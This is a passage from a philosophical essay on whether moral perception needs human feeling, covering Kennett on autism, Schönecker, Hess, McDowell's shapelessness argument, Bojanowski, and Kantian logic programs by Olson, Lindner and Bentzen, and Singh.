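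Adolphs and colleagues (2005) had found something similar in a woman with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is important for fear. She couldn't recognise fear in photographs of faces because she wasn't looking at the eyes. When the researchers told her to look there, she recognised fear normally. An agent without feelings might similarly do well with a good rule about where to look, although the researchers could give the woman that rule only because they already knew that eyes show fear.

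### Kennett on autism

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett compared psychopathic and autistic people. She took both groups to lack typical empathy, meaning the ready ability to sense and share what others feel. If morality depended on empathy, as philosophers in the tradition of David Hume tend to think, both groups should be indifferent to it. Yet many autistic people care about fairness, worry about having hurt somebody, and work hard to find out what they ought to do. Kennett concluded that a moral agent needs to care about acting for good reasons, which is closer to Kant's view than to Hume's.

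Temple Grandin, an autistic animal scientist who figures in this debate, has written about how she learned to get along with others. She sorted rules into categories, such as really bad things, rules of courtesy, and acts that are illegal but not bad. Most people pick up these distinctions without trying, but she learned many of them through observation and deliberate thought.

Later critics have questioned Kennett's picture of autism. Dziobek and colleagues (2008) showed photographs of people in emotional situations to 17 adults with Asperger syndrome, now diagnosed as autism, and 18 other adults. The autistic participants were less accurate in identifying what the people felt, but they reported as much concern for them as the others did. The sociologist Damian Milton (2012), who is autistic, argued that the misunderstanding is mutual, since non-autistic people are also bad at reading autistic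 people. The philosopher Victoria McGeer (2008) accepted that autistic people can be moral agents without typical empathy but thought that their morality still comes from feeling, in particular a strong desire for order.

If these critics are right, Kennett's examples show that a person can be moral without quickly reading other people's feelings, not that anyone can be moral without feeling. That is still a useful result. Someone who cares but reads faces poorly may fail to see that a colleague is upset. Once she learns that she misses such things, she can ask, and her concern gives her a reason to, much as Herman's driver adjusts her mirrors when she discovers her blind spot. Someone who reads faces well but doesn't care may have no reason to look at them. So concern for others may help people notice mainly by keeping them checking, although studies that present a photograph and ask a question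 can't confirm this.

### Schönecker and Hess on agents that feel nothing

The German philosopher Dieter Schönecker argues that no computer could have practical reason, the power to recognise and will what is good. He does so in a chapter of *Kant and Artificial Intelligence*, a collection that Kim and Schönecker edited in 2022. A Kantian could get there quickly by saying that practical reason must be free and that the laws of physics determine what computers do. Schönecker prefers an argument from moral feeling:

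1. Human beings have inclinations that may conflict with the moral law, so the law reaches them as a command.
2. They can't prove that the command binds them. They recognise that it does through the feeling of respect.
3. A feeling exists only if somebody feels it, so there must be something that it is like to have it.
4. There is nothing that it is like to be a computer.
5. A computer therefore has no feeling of respect, and can't understand the categorical imperative as a command.

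For the third step he draws on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she leaves it and sees something red, she learns what red looks like. Schönecker infers that knowing how a system works is not the same as knowing what it experiences. That may be so, but then the story doesn't support the fourth step, because if physical facts don't reveal what a brain experiences, they can't reveal that a computer experiences nothing.

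Schönecker himself grants that if minds evolved out of unconscious matter, they might one day arise in a computer. He thinks this very unlikely, because a computer is primitive compared with a brain and gives us no more reason to suspect a mind than a sewing machine does. He also faces a difficulty about a holy will, which has no contrary inclinations and so never experiences the law as a command. Such a will seems to be moral without the feeling of respect, and one might ask why a machine couldn't be too. He answers that a holy being wills the good while a computer wills nothing, but he admits that it isn't easy to say what willing for the sake of the law is without feeling.

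Schönecker's argument has less to do with noticing than its conclusion suggests. On his account, a person recognises through respect that she is bound by the law, and works out through reason what the law requires. He thinks a machine could probably run a universalisation test. He also declines to defend the argument that computers lack the power of judgment because they have only rules to work with, since what people call judgment might be a quick, unconscious weighing that itself follows rules. So even if he is right, a computer could pick out all the relevant features of a case and reach the correct verdict, although it would act only in accordance with duty and never from duty.

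The American philosopher Kendy Hess (2018) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Does the Machine Need a Ghost?*, where the machine is a company. She argues that a highly organised company can have its own beliefs and commitments and act on them for reasons, although it has no conscious experience. If so, it can meet Kant's requirements for moral agency, and Kantian obligations bind it.

Hess and Schönecker disagree about whether respect for the law has to be felt. Kant's own statements support both views, as Ware explains in *Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation*. Kant insists that moral motivation must come from a feeling of respect, but he insists just as firmly that to act from respect is simply to recognise the law's value and authority. If recognition is enough, a company might show respect by treating a principle as settling what it will do, even when that reduces its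 profit, but it can't if the recognition has to be felt. A Kantian who sides with Hess must explain why Kant called respect a feeling, and one who sides with Schönecker must explain what the feeling adds to the recognition.

Companies are an awkward test of whether noticing requires feeling, because people do their noticing for them. Suppose the letting agent's firm tells its staff to ask every caller whether she has somewhere to sleep that night. The firm feels nothing, and its staff may feel very little by the end of a long shift, but the woman with the child would now be heard. Whoever thought of the question, though, had probably once worried about where to sleep or listened to someone who had.

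## Whether a non-human reasoner could notice the same things

The letting agent's firm can tell its staff to ask callers where they will sleep only because somebody thought of the question. A non-human reasoner that never sleeps and has never feared having nowhere to go might also have thought of it after studying enough people, or it might have filled the questionnaire with other things. The statement that moral perception is human could mean either of two things about such a reasoner.

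### Human content and a human faculty

One claim, about content, is that the things people notice may be human because they concern what harms and helps beings like us. A night without shelter matters because human bodies need warmth and sleep, and a false promise matters because people plan around one another's word. Herman's middle theory consists largely of facts like these. The other claim, about the ability to notice, is that only a being who shares human concerns can pick these things out, however much it knows.

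Even if what we notice concerns human needs, it doesn't follow that only a human mind can notice it. A pet lizard can't warm itself, and it stops digesting its food if its tank is too cold. A vet doesn't have this problem, but she has learned that lizards do, so when she visits the owner she notices the cold tank before he does. She is using a human mind to notice what a reptile needs. A Martian could similarly learn that people need sleep and rely on promises, and could listen for callers who have nowhere to go.

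The vet may still depend on concerns she shares with the rest of us. Sharing our concerns can mean having the same needs, caring about the needs of others, or finding the same situations alike. She doesn't have a lizard's needs, but she presumably cares whether the animal lives, and she learned her trade from people who sorted cases much as she does. The best argument for a human faculty concerns the third meaning, a shared sense of which situations are alike.

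### McDowell and Cavell on going on in the same way

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, takes kindness as his example. A kind person reliably acts kindly when a situation calls for it, because she is aware that it does. McDowell calls this sensitivity a sort of perceptual capacity. She needn't have the word "kind", since she may think of what she does simply as the thing to do. She must also be able to tell when hurt feelings are not the important fact. If a decision will upset one person but another has a right to it, indulging the first would be wrong, so a kind person must be sensitive to fairness too. McDowell extends this to every virtue and concludes that there is only one sensitivity, to whatever a situation requires.

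In another of McDowell's examples, someone misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. She knows that the party will be fun and that her friend needs comforting, and she sees the friend's trouble as the fact that matters. McDowell says that for a virtuous person, such a fact silences the attractions of the party rather than outweighing them, so for the moment they give her no reason to go. This notion of salience is stronger than Herman's, since a feature that Herman's rules pick out may turn out to make no difference.

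McDowell doubts that anyone could write down what the virtuous person knows. Mechanically applying any code, however subtle, would in some cases seem wrong even to the person who wrote it. Kant had argued that a rule can't specify when to apply it. McDowell adds that ethics has no complete rule to apply, so he has to explain what makes a person's judgments consistent across cases.

He borrows an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and can't be persuaded that this is a mistake. Everything the pupil wrote up to 1000 was consistent with the teacher's rule, but evidently he was doing something other than adding 2. Any finite series of correct answers leaves this possibility open, yet we are confident that ordinary pupils won't go on to write 1004.

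McDowell uses a passage by the American philosopher Stanley Cavell to explain where this confidence comes from. People learn words in some situations and then use them in new ones, and nothing guarantees that they will all do so in the same way. Cavell says that they mostly do because of "our sharing routes of interest and feeling", which includes finding the same things funny, outrageous or similar. He calls this vision both simple and terrifying. McDowell compares the terror to vertigo, and thinks people try to escape it by imagining that rules keep them on course like rails. He thinks that even mathematics depends on shared responses, but that this is easy to overlook because mathematics has no hard cases on which competent people keep disagreeing.

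If McDowell and Cavell are right, a non-human reasoner could learn the word "kind" from the same examples as a human child, reason without error, and still apply it to different things than the child would.

### Cruelty seen from outside

The word "cruel" expresses what philosophers call a thick concept. *Thick Evaluation* (Kirchin, 2017) introduces the idea by comparing "bad" with "wicked". If I tell you Maddy is bad, you learn that I disapprove of her. If I say she is wicked, you also learn something about what she is like. Some philosophers, whom Kirchin calls separationists, think every thick concept divides into a descriptive part and an evaluative part.

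*Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011) illustrates the simplest version of this view with "tactful". Applied to cruelty, it would mean that an act is cruel if and only if it has some non-evaluative feature C and is bad because it has C. An outsider would then only need to detect C, and could leave it to us to judge the act bad.

Suppose a Martian has excellent senses and no interest in whether anyone suffers. People tell it that the following acts were cruel:

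- A prison guard holds back a man's letters because he enjoys watching him wait for the post.
- A father imitates his son's stammer in front of guests.
- A dog's owner hears it whining outside on a freezing night and can't be bothered to get up.
- A manager asks an employee all about the house he is buying, for her own amusement, when she knows she will dismiss him on Monday.

The Martian first guesses that cruel acts cause bodily pain. This covers the dog but not the letters, and it wrongly includes dentistry. Its next guess is that cruel people cause distress on purpose. This covers the guard but not the dog's owner, whose only purpose was to stay in bed, and it wrongly includes anyone who directs a horror film. "Causing distress, or allowing it, for no good reason" is much better, but the Martian then has to tell good reasons from bad ones. A coach who makes an exhausted runner do another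 lap may have a good reason if the race is next week, and a bad one if he is annoyed with her. The dog's owner had a reason too, since he was warm and comfortable. To see why that wasn't good enough, the Martian would have to understand how much a night in the frost matters compared with getting out of bed, and C was supposed to work without that kind of understanding.

This is the shapelessness that Tsu took from McDowell, who described it in his 1981 article "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following". McDowell adds that we may need to understand an evaluative word to see why the things it applies to belong together. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes the passage as the usual source of the thesis that evaluative concepts are shapeless. McDowell accepts that two acts can't differ in cruelty without differing in some other respect. Each cruel act is cruel because of ordinary facts about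 it, such as the frost or the stammer, but these facts may have nothing in common from one cruel act to the next.

McDowell's target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes rather than describe how things are. According to Croom's *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, non-cognitivists think that thick concepts have a descriptive shape, so people can master them independently of evaluation. The Martian was trying to master them in this way.

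The Martian could have done better with a richer vocabulary. Herman calls a man who secretly enjoys his victims' distress cruel, but not an anxious woman who hurts people in similar ways. A Martian could learn what each of them enjoys without approving or disapproving of it. "Takes pleasure in another's distress" fits both the guard and the manager. It doesn't define cruelty, because the dog's owner was cruel without taking pleasure in the dog's distress. But it does suggest that some of the Martian's trouble came from looking only at injuries and outward behaviour.

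Väyrynen raises the more general difficulty that shapelessness may have nothing special to do with value. The states we call pain may have nothing physical in common either, because very different bodies could produce them. A biologist who couldn't define pain physically might still learn to recognise it by what causes it and how it makes an animal behave, even in animals whose pains are quite unlike her own. So even if cruel acts share no feature that a camera could record, it doesn't follow that the Martian must care about suffering to recognise them.

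Väyrynen also points out that McDowell only tries to remove a prejudice against the idea that evaluative concepts are shapeless, and doesn't argue that they are. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has found anyone explicitly defending is Kirchin's earlier claim that the evaluative is shapeless for all we know, and he replies that for all we know it isn't.

Kirchin's book contains a more radical suggestion, that even "similar" and "relevant" may be evaluative concepts. If so, the Martian couldn't begin by sorting cases neutrally, because it would have to evaluate them to decide which similarities counted. But the same would be true when it sorted rocks or stars, so this would not be a special obstacle to noticing cruelty.

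A Kantian who uses McDowell's argument also risks committing herself to particularism, the view that moral judgment doesn't depend on principles. Roberts argues that anyone who denies that thick concepts can be divided into parts is committed to shapelessness, and through it to particularism. The Kantian would then be relying on particularism to show that a machine can't apply moral principles properly. She could instead defend the weaker claim that principles hold for all rational beings but only some of those beings can recognise every case to which the principles apply.

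### What a finite learner can pick up

Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a reason to think that an outsider could learn what people learn. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000, reprinted 2024) begins with the way ordinary information changes moral verdicts. We hear that someone broke a promise, and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we hear that she had to break it to save a life, and decide that she was right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict. A Martian could also find out each of the facts that changed our minds.

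If finite minds can extend a concept to new cases only when those cases share a pattern, then cruel acts must share one. Two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they differ descriptively, so the pattern must lie in the descriptive facts, even if nobody can put it into words. If so, a sufficiently capable non-human reasoner ought to be able to find it too.

McDowell had replied to this kind of argument in 1979. He agrees that the teaching is sparse. A pupil sees a few instances, hears some talk about why each was the thing to do, and goes on to new ones by herself. McDowell thinks this would be just as remarkable if she were following a hidden formula, because she would have to guess the formula from the same few instances. He prefers to say that people start with a common nature and form of life, and that a little instruction is enough to change which situations strike them as alike.

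A pattern in the examples isn't enough to determine how to continue it. The series 2, 4, 6, 8 fits the formula 2n. It also fits 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4), because the extra product is zero for each of the first four terms. The next term is 10 by the first formula and 34 by the second. Infinitely many other formulas also fit, so the four numbers can't determine which one to use. Pupils write 10 because it strikes them as more of the same, but a learner who found 34 more natural would have made no mistake about the examples.

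This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that if a pattern exists, every intelligent learner would find it. Even if all cruel acts share a descriptive pattern, the Martian might learn a different one that also fits the cases it has seen.

McDowell's argument is weaker as a case that only human beings could find the right pattern. Further examples rule out some of the rival patterns, and people could correct a Martian's mistakes as they correct a child's. On McDowell's own account, the Martian needs a tendency to find the same situations alike as human beings do. He doesn't show that a being must care about suffering to have this tendency, although in human beings the two probably develop together.

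McDowell's defenders could say that no amount of training guarantees that the Martian will agree with us about the next case. But McDowell holds that this is just as true of human pupils, and he doesn't think we should worry about it constantly. We expect a child to extend "cruel" to new cases as we do partly because she resembles us in so many other ways. With the Martian we would have only its past judgments, which would be most useful for predicting how it would judge similar cases.

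McDowell also allows, in a note, that someone who doesn't share a way of thinking might still appreciate how things look to those who do, if it has "sufficient affinity" with her own. For example, an atheist historian who doesn't believe in sin might still learn what a medieval monk would have counted as pride, because she knows what it is to examine her own motives. Affinity comes in degrees, and McDowell doesn't say how much of our outlook a non-human reasoner would need to share to notice what we do.

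### Kant's holy will and a perfect AI

The Martian took no interest in anyone's suffering, but another non-human reasoner might be morally better than we are. Kant's holy will, which has no inclinations against the moral law, would be one. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that imperatives don't apply to it, because "you ought to keep your promise" is a command only to someone who might break it.

In *Is Perfect AI Angelic?*, Bojanowski argues that a perfect artificial intelligence would not be the angel of Kant's theory. A self-driving car that always did what the categorical imperative requires might seem to be such a being, because it has no selfish interests to distract it and nothing to tempt it. Bojanowski is discussing systems built on deep neural networks and sets aside artificial general intelligence.

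Bojanowski argues that an AI lacks moral consciousness. A person who breaks the moral law is still aware of breaking it. She recognises that others couldn't all act as she is acting, and she feels a humiliating pain. Bojanowski thinks an AI can have neither the recognition nor the pain, because it acts on statistical patterns. People have conditioned it, much as Pavlov conditioned his dog, to do what they think everyone could do. He calls such an AI "shmoral", meaning that it has a substitute for morality. Schönecker allowed that a computer might act in accordance with duty, though never from duty, but Bojanowski denies that it can do either. He thinks shmoral agents have obligations of a sort, because they can reason and affect the world, but that they have no dignity and people may use them merely as means.

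Bojanowski's comparison does help with a question Schönecker left open, namely how a holy being could be moral without ever feeling the moral law as a command. Some philosophers have said that for a perfect being the law just describes how it behaves, as the law of gravity describes a falling stone. Bojanowski thinks that a holy being recognises the law as a standard but doesn't feel obliged by it. On this view, it would understand that deceiving the lender is wrong, not merely be unable to deceive him.

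A holy will would not by itself make an agent good at noticing what is morally salient. Kant's chief example of a holy will is God, who knows everything and so can't overlook a caller's need. An artificial agent with an equally good will but ordinary limits on its knowledge might do what the moral law required of every maxim it framed, and still misdescribe the case by framing the same maxim about deposits as the letting agent.

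Bojanowski's argument also does not show that a shmoral system would miss more than people do. It might pick out every caller in urgent need without understanding why need matters. His remark that such systems have only proxies for moral content suggests how they could fail, because a proxy doesn't always match what it stands for. A system that had learned to detect distress from crying and raised voices could miss a woman who said flatly that she had to leave home that night.

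Having no inclinations might also help a system notice some things. Wilson's would-be heir described his attentions to a rich relative as beneficence because he wanted her money. A system that wanted nothing would have no such motive for choosing the flattering description, although it could still learn to describe things that way from people who had that motive.

### An artificial viewpoint as a corrective

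Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, thinks the best reason to build artificial agents is that they differ from people. People become more objective by comparing their views with those of others, and science and other institutions help them do it. But comparing views can only remove errors that people don't all share. Gudmunsen says that consulting more humans to correct a shared human bias is like drying oneself with a wet towel. Aliens would probably be more useful than machines for this purpose, but we have not encountered any.

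When several reasoners look for wrongs, how much they differ could matter more than how skilled they are. Suppose three people each miss 30 per cent of some kind of wrong. If their misses are independent, all three will miss the same wrong 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If they grew up with the same blind spot, they may all miss the same 30 per cent, and a fourth person like them would not help. A non-human reasoner that also missed 30 per cent, but independently of them, would cut the share that everyone missed to 9 per cent. It would probably also add false alarms that no human would have raised.

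The benefit of an outsider depends on its having its own viewpoint. Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must have intentional states, such as beliefs, must respond to moral reasons, and must be autonomous, though it needn't be conscious. Artificial agents normally fail because they can't both respond to moral reasons and be autonomous. A machine that defers to people on moral questions may respond to the right reasons, but it isn't autonomous, and it would presumably repeat many of their oversights. Gudmunsen thinks most deliberately designed systems also lack autonomy, and so proposes that artificial agents should evolve, building on research in artificial life. Even if these agents fell short of full moral agency, they might respond to some moral reasons in their own way.

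If McDowell is right, this proposal is riskier than it sounds. The less an evolved agent has in common with us, the less reason we have to expect it to apply "cruel" to new cases as we do. It might recognise a kind of cruelty that humans have always ignored, or it might go wrong like the pupil who writes 1004. From outside, either would look like a confident judgment that nobody else shares. Gudmunsen grants that it is unclear whether human groups would make good use of the extra diversity.

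To use it well, people would have to tell whether it had found something morally important that they had missed or was mistaken about what matters. Suppose the letting agent's firm has such a reasoner review its calls, and it reports two patterns that none of the staff had noticed. Staff cut short callers who apologise a lot, and those callers seldom get a flat. Staff also take longer to let flats with an odd number of windows. Both reports are true, and the reasoner marks both as needing moral attention.

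It would be better to ask what difference each pattern makes to someone than to rely on the agent's consistency or a vote among the staff. The agent may object to odd numbers of windows every time, and the staff are the people whose attention may need correcting. The callers who apologise lose a chance of a home for a reason unrelated to their claim to one, whereas the delay over windows may harm nobody. This test applies Herman's standard for rules of salience to a rule that no human taught.

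The firm could also ask the callers. Some might recognise a grievance they had never put into words, as tenants did once they could talk about gentrification. The staff could also act on the report for a month and see what else they learned. If they let apologetic callers finish and found that many were leaving violent homes, acting on the report would have led them to a problem they already knew to be serious.

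All these checks rely on human judgment at some point, which limits what an outsider could teach us. If the outsider noticed a real wrong that was too remote from any human concern, the wrong would fail every check and look just like the windows. Slave-owners who applied the same checks using their own judgment would have dismissed the complaints of the people they enslaved. A report that fails the checks may therefore be worth keeping and testing again, preferably with different people.

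A report could also pass for bad reasons. McDowell points out that when someone doesn't see what we see, a skilful description of the case will sometimes persuade her. An artificial agent that described things skilfully enough might also persuade people that the windows matter. The firm would learn more from what callers told an interviewer who had never read the report.

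## Programs that test maxims by formal logic

Some computer scientists have worked on a reasoner that has a moral principle but no perception. Someone writes a maxim and some facts in a formal language, and the program uses logic to determine whether the maxim passes Kant's test. This is about as close as anyone has come to building a purely rational agent. Its only information about the world is what people have written down.

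### The language of Olson's logic

Olson (2026) gives a detailed example, the Formula of the Universal Law Logic, with written proofs in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, a preprint that has not yet been peer reviewed. Many earlier systems worked from a list of rules such as "do not harm". Under such rules, a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient does wrong unless someone adds an exception, and the reasons for an action don't count. Olson wants to replace the list with a single principle for judging an action together with its purpose.

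In this language, Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)) means that an agent called Karli makes a false promise to Jan. "Causes" links an action, or the omission of one, to a result, and "Wills" links an agent to what she aims at. "For" joins an action to a purpose and so expresses a maxim. Karli wants to promise Jan repayment that will never come, so that she can afford to travel. Her maxim is:

For(Does(karli, falsePromise(jan)), HasTravelMoney(karli))

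Many philosophers would add the circumstances in which she intends to act. Olson leaves circumstances out for now because people could tailor them to get the verdict they wanted.

A few rules describe a rational agent without mentioning right or wrong. If she wills something, she doesn't will its opposite, and she wills whatever follows from it. She must be alive to will anything. If she acts on a maxim, she believes her action will help bring about her purpose.

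Olson turns a maxim into a universal law by replacing names with variables. The agent's name and any names in the purpose become "everyone", while names that occur only in the action become "someone". Karli's maxim therefore becomes the law that everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to someone. Her maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when she wills both the maxim and this law.

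Olson follows O'Neill and another Kantian, Christine Korsgaard, in reading the contradiction as a practical one. A maxim fails if acting on it would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone did so. Olson prefers this test to asking whether such a world is conceivable, because murder, unlike promising, doesn't depend on a convention, and a world full of murders is easy to conceive.

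### The false promise, step by step

The principle and the maxim don't produce a verdict by themselves. Olson also supplies three facts about Karli's world:

- Somebody besides Karli wills to have money to travel.
- A promise to repay gets a person travel money only if the lender believes it.
- A lender believes such a promise only if nobody makes false promises to repay.

The proof then goes like this:

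1. Karli wills the universal law, under which everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise.
2. Since somebody else wills to have travel money, there is at least one false promise in the world she wills.
3. Lenders in that world therefore don't believe promises to repay.
4. A promise that nobody believes doesn't get anyone money. Karli therefore wills that her own false promise is not a means to travel money.
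5. She also wills her maxim, so she wills that her false promise is a means to travel money.
6. A rational agent can't will both, so the maxim is impermissible.

Olson doesn't vary the facts, but the verdict depends heavily on them. If someone leaves out the fact about when lenders believe promises, the proof stops after the second step. False promises are still everywhere in the universal world, but nothing implies that lenders stop believing promises, so Karli can will both her maxim and its law. The verdict changes to permissible, although every inference is still correct.

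Olson includes a safeguard that treats a maxim as impermissible unless the logic can prove it permissible. This doesn't help when facts are missing, because the absence of a contradiction proves a maxim permissible. Deleting a fact can remove a contradiction but can't create one. So the fewer facts people supply, the more the test allows, and with no facts it would forbid almost nothing.

Adding a fact can also cause problems. Taken literally, Olson's fact about lenders means that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust. Karli's own false promise is then enough to produce the contradiction, even without the universal law. Worse, if someone adds the true statement that somebody, somewhere, makes a false promise to repay, it follows that no lender believes any promise and no promise gets anyone money. The maxim of an honest borrower who intends to repay then contradicts itself, so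 the logic forbids honest borrowing.

Olson recognises that a language with only "all" and "some" can't express the fact that promising survives the occasional broken promise, and plans to add terms such as "few" and "most". If lenders believed promises as long as most people kept them, the honest borrower would pass and Karli would probably still fail. Somebody would then have to find out how much dishonesty lenders tolerate.

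### Murder, surgery and help

In Olson's next case, Karli plans to murder Jan, the other candidate for a job, to be hired and keep the job securely. The proof relies on the facts that murdering a rival secures the job only if nobody murders you, and that someone else wants to be hired over Karli. In the universal world, this other person murders Karli, so murdering Jan no longer gets Karli what she wants.

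But suppose Jan applied only to please her mother, and nobody except Karli wants the job. Then no one in the universal world has Karli's reason to murder Karli, so her maxim passes. Olson calls the assumption that Karli has rivals a strong one, but defends it by arguing that she can never be certain she has none. That may preserve the verdict that her maxim fails, but it seems an odd explanation of why killing Jan is wrong.

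Olson contrasts the murder with a case in which Karli is a surgeon who cuts into Jan to save her life. Cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did it, so the maxim passes without an exception for surgery. Olson describes the patient as willing, but her consent does not affect the result, because an operation can save the life of someone who has refused it. Consent would matter only if somebody added a fact, perhaps that people avoid hospitals where surgeons ignore refusals.

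The remaining case is a maxim of never helping anyone, in order to have time for leisure. Olson supplies the facts that everyone wants leisure and that nobody stays alive without someone else's help. If everyone acted on the maxim, no one would help Karli and she would not be alive, yet she must be alive to will anything. Because this contradiction concerns a condition of willing rather than her particular purpose, Olson classes the result as an imperfect duty to help someone at some point. Oddly, obligations in this logic keep the purpose of the original maxim, so Karli's obligation is, strictly, to help somebody in order to have leisure time.

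Human beings need help from others, such as feeding when they are infants and doctors when they are ill. A machine that could maintain itself might not, and the same test would then allow it never to help anyone. This fits Kant's view that a principle can hold for all rational beings while what it requires depends on what they are like, but it would worry anyone who hoped to make machines considerate by giving them the formula of universal law.

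Olson assumes throughout that someone else has already framed the maxim, and calls this "a sincere limitation". If we describe the murder as Karli destroying a collection of cells, which is true, her maxim may come out as permissible. Adding the fact that these cells are Jan's body would not fix this. The cells appear only in the action, so Olson's way of forming a universal law turns them into "some collection of cells", and the detail that made the act a killing is lost before the test begins. The law is then that everyone who wants to get a job over a rival destroys some cells or other, which people can do by slicing a carrot.

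### Powers, Lindner and Bentzen

In *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, Powers (2006) considered three ways such a machine might work. It could deduce actions straightforwardly from facts. It could use a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact may cancel a conclusion. Or it could treat moral deliberation like belief revision, where a person who learns something new adjusts her other beliefs until they fit together.

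*Deontological Machine Ethics* warns that a consistency test may be vacuous because it would forbid only maxims that obviously contradict themselves. Karli's maxim, for example, contains no contradiction until someone mentions what lenders believe. The paper suggests supplementing the test with subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules. People would presumably have to write these too, and their choices would determine much of what the machine could detect.

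Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, point out that Powers gave no detailed formalization. They supply one, with working software, but for the formula of humanity. The user draws up a causal model of a situation, listing the possible actions, their consequences, the goal of each action, the people involved, and whether each event affects each person for better or worse.

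On their definition, an action treats someone as an end if at least one of its goals benefits her and none harms her. It treats her as a means if something that helps bring about a goal affects her. An action is permissible if everyone it treats as a means is also treated as an end. Suppose Bob gives Alice flowers because seeing Alice pleased will make Celia happy. Everybody benefits, but the program classifies the gift as impermissible because Alice's happiness is only a means to Celia's. If the user adds Alice's happiness to Bob's goals, the program classifies the same gift as permissible.

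Lindner and Bentzen also offer a wider definition, on which an action treats someone as a means if any of its direct consequences affects her. The user has to choose between the two definitions, which give different results for pulling a lever that diverts a tram from five people towards one. On the narrower definition, the one person isn't a means, because his death doesn't help to save the others, so pulling the lever is permissible. On the wider definition he is a means, and since no goal of the action benefits him, pulling the lever is impermissible.

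In the false promise example, Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice and means to keep it. The model includes the borrowing, the keeping and their effects on both people, but no promise and no deception. The program correctly forbids the loan, but only because the user has entered two minus signs next to Alice's name, one for the borrowing and one for Bob's keeping the money. Without those two entries, which Lindner and Bentzen don't try removing, nothing in the model would affect Alice and the program would permit Bob's plan.

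Lindner and Bentzen also consider a case in which Alice is drowning and Bob would rather not rescue her. He isn't using her as a means, so both definitions permit him to walk away. Lindner and Bentzen therefore add the principle that, among permissible actions, one should choose the action whose goals benefit the most people, and this requires the rescue. Their model can't handle Kant's example of a man who neglects his talents, because laziness and hard work each benefit him and nothing else in the model distinguishes them.

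A model contains only what the agent considers possible, and Lindner and Bentzen say that she need not consider people she didn't know she was affecting. This is sensible if the question is whether she knowingly used anyone. But if a letting agent mistook a plea for shelter for a remark about moving dates, the model would include no one in need, and the program would not flag any wrongdoing. Lindner and Bentzen hope, among other things, that the program will help people compare what each side in a moral discussion considers relevant. People must enter all the morally important features themselves, which may be an advantage for that purpose.

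### Singh's automated prover

*Automated Kantian Ethics* (Singh, 2022) goes further in mechanising the formula of universal law. It uses Isabelle, software that can search for and check proofs, and adds about a hundred lines to an existing logic of obligation. Both Singh and Olson look for a practical contradiction, but only Singh includes circumstances in the maxim, giving it the form "in circumstances C, do act A for goal G".

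While building the system, Singh discovered that the formula becomes inconsistent if it applies to maxims whose circumstances already contain the act and goal, such as eating breakfast in order to eat breakfast when one is eating breakfast. Singh excluded such maxims, and a separate tool then confirmed that the remaining theory was consistent. Singh says that the literature on Kant doesn't discuss this restriction.

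Singh's program proves that lying is wrong and joking is not. The proofs require a definition of each and the assumption that nobody will believe a particular falsehood if everyone tells it. A liar and a joker both knowingly say something false, but only the liar's goal requires somebody to believe it, so only the liar's plan fails when everyone adopts it.

The definitions are reasonable, but someone has to decide which one applies to a given remark. Suppose a man falsely tells a colleague that she has been sacked, because he wants to see her reaction. He may call this a joke, but his amusement depends on her believing him, so by Singh's definition it is a lie. The program would classify it as a lie only if the person who entered the case had realised that the man's amusement depended on her belief.

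Redescription matters even more in the problem of a murderer who comes to the door and asks where his victim is. If everyone lied to murderers, it seems that murderers would stop believing them, and the lie would fail the test. Korsgaard answers that the murderer must hide his intentions, so the maxim is really one of lying to a liar. Singh's program proves that this is permissible, but Korsgaard had already supplied the moral insight by choosing that description. According to a comment in the proof, the common-sense assumptions Singh supplied were too weak to produce a prohibition, so the proof doesn't use them. The lie passes because the program lacks a fact that would rule it out, just as Karli's promise passed once the fact about lenders was missing.

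Singh also tested the system against eight properties that a Kantian theory ought to have, such as that obligations never contradict one another. The system passed all eight tests, while the underlying logic alone passed none and Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalization passed two. These are good tests of whether Singh has captured the formula, but none of them tests whether the system can get from a situation to the right maxim.

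### Learning the facts from data

People could investigate facts about lenders and murderers instead of assuming them. In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) propose a method that uses data in this way. Philosophers justify the principles, logic derives from them a "test proposition" that must be true if a given plan is ethical, and data show whether it is true. They distrust systems that learn their values from human behaviour, since people are often prejudiced and sometimes fail to notice wrongdoing when it suits them not to.

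Suppose I steal a watch from a shop because I want it and can get away with it. The test proposition is that I can rationally believe that everyone with these reasons could steal while the reasons still applied to me. A researcher could ask shop owners what they would do if theft became common. They would presumably install better security, so I could no longer get away with it, and the plan is therefore unethical. Similarly, a designer might want a self-driving ambulance to use its siren on every trip so that it arrives sooner. If data show that drivers would begin to ignore sirens, this plan also fails the test.

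This improves on writing the facts by hand. A survey could measure how many broken promises lenders will tolerate, which would replace Olson's assumption that they tolerate none. But the data only determine whether a test proposition is true, and that proposition comes from a plan somebody has already described.

Kim and colleagues say that the plan should contain the most general set of conditions that the agent takes to justify the action. My plan should therefore mention an item in a shop rather than a watch, since I would have stolen a pen just as happily. This rule works well for irrelevant details, such as the colour of the shop's carpet, because they are not part of my justification. It helps less with relevant details that an agent has missed, because these are not part of her justification either.

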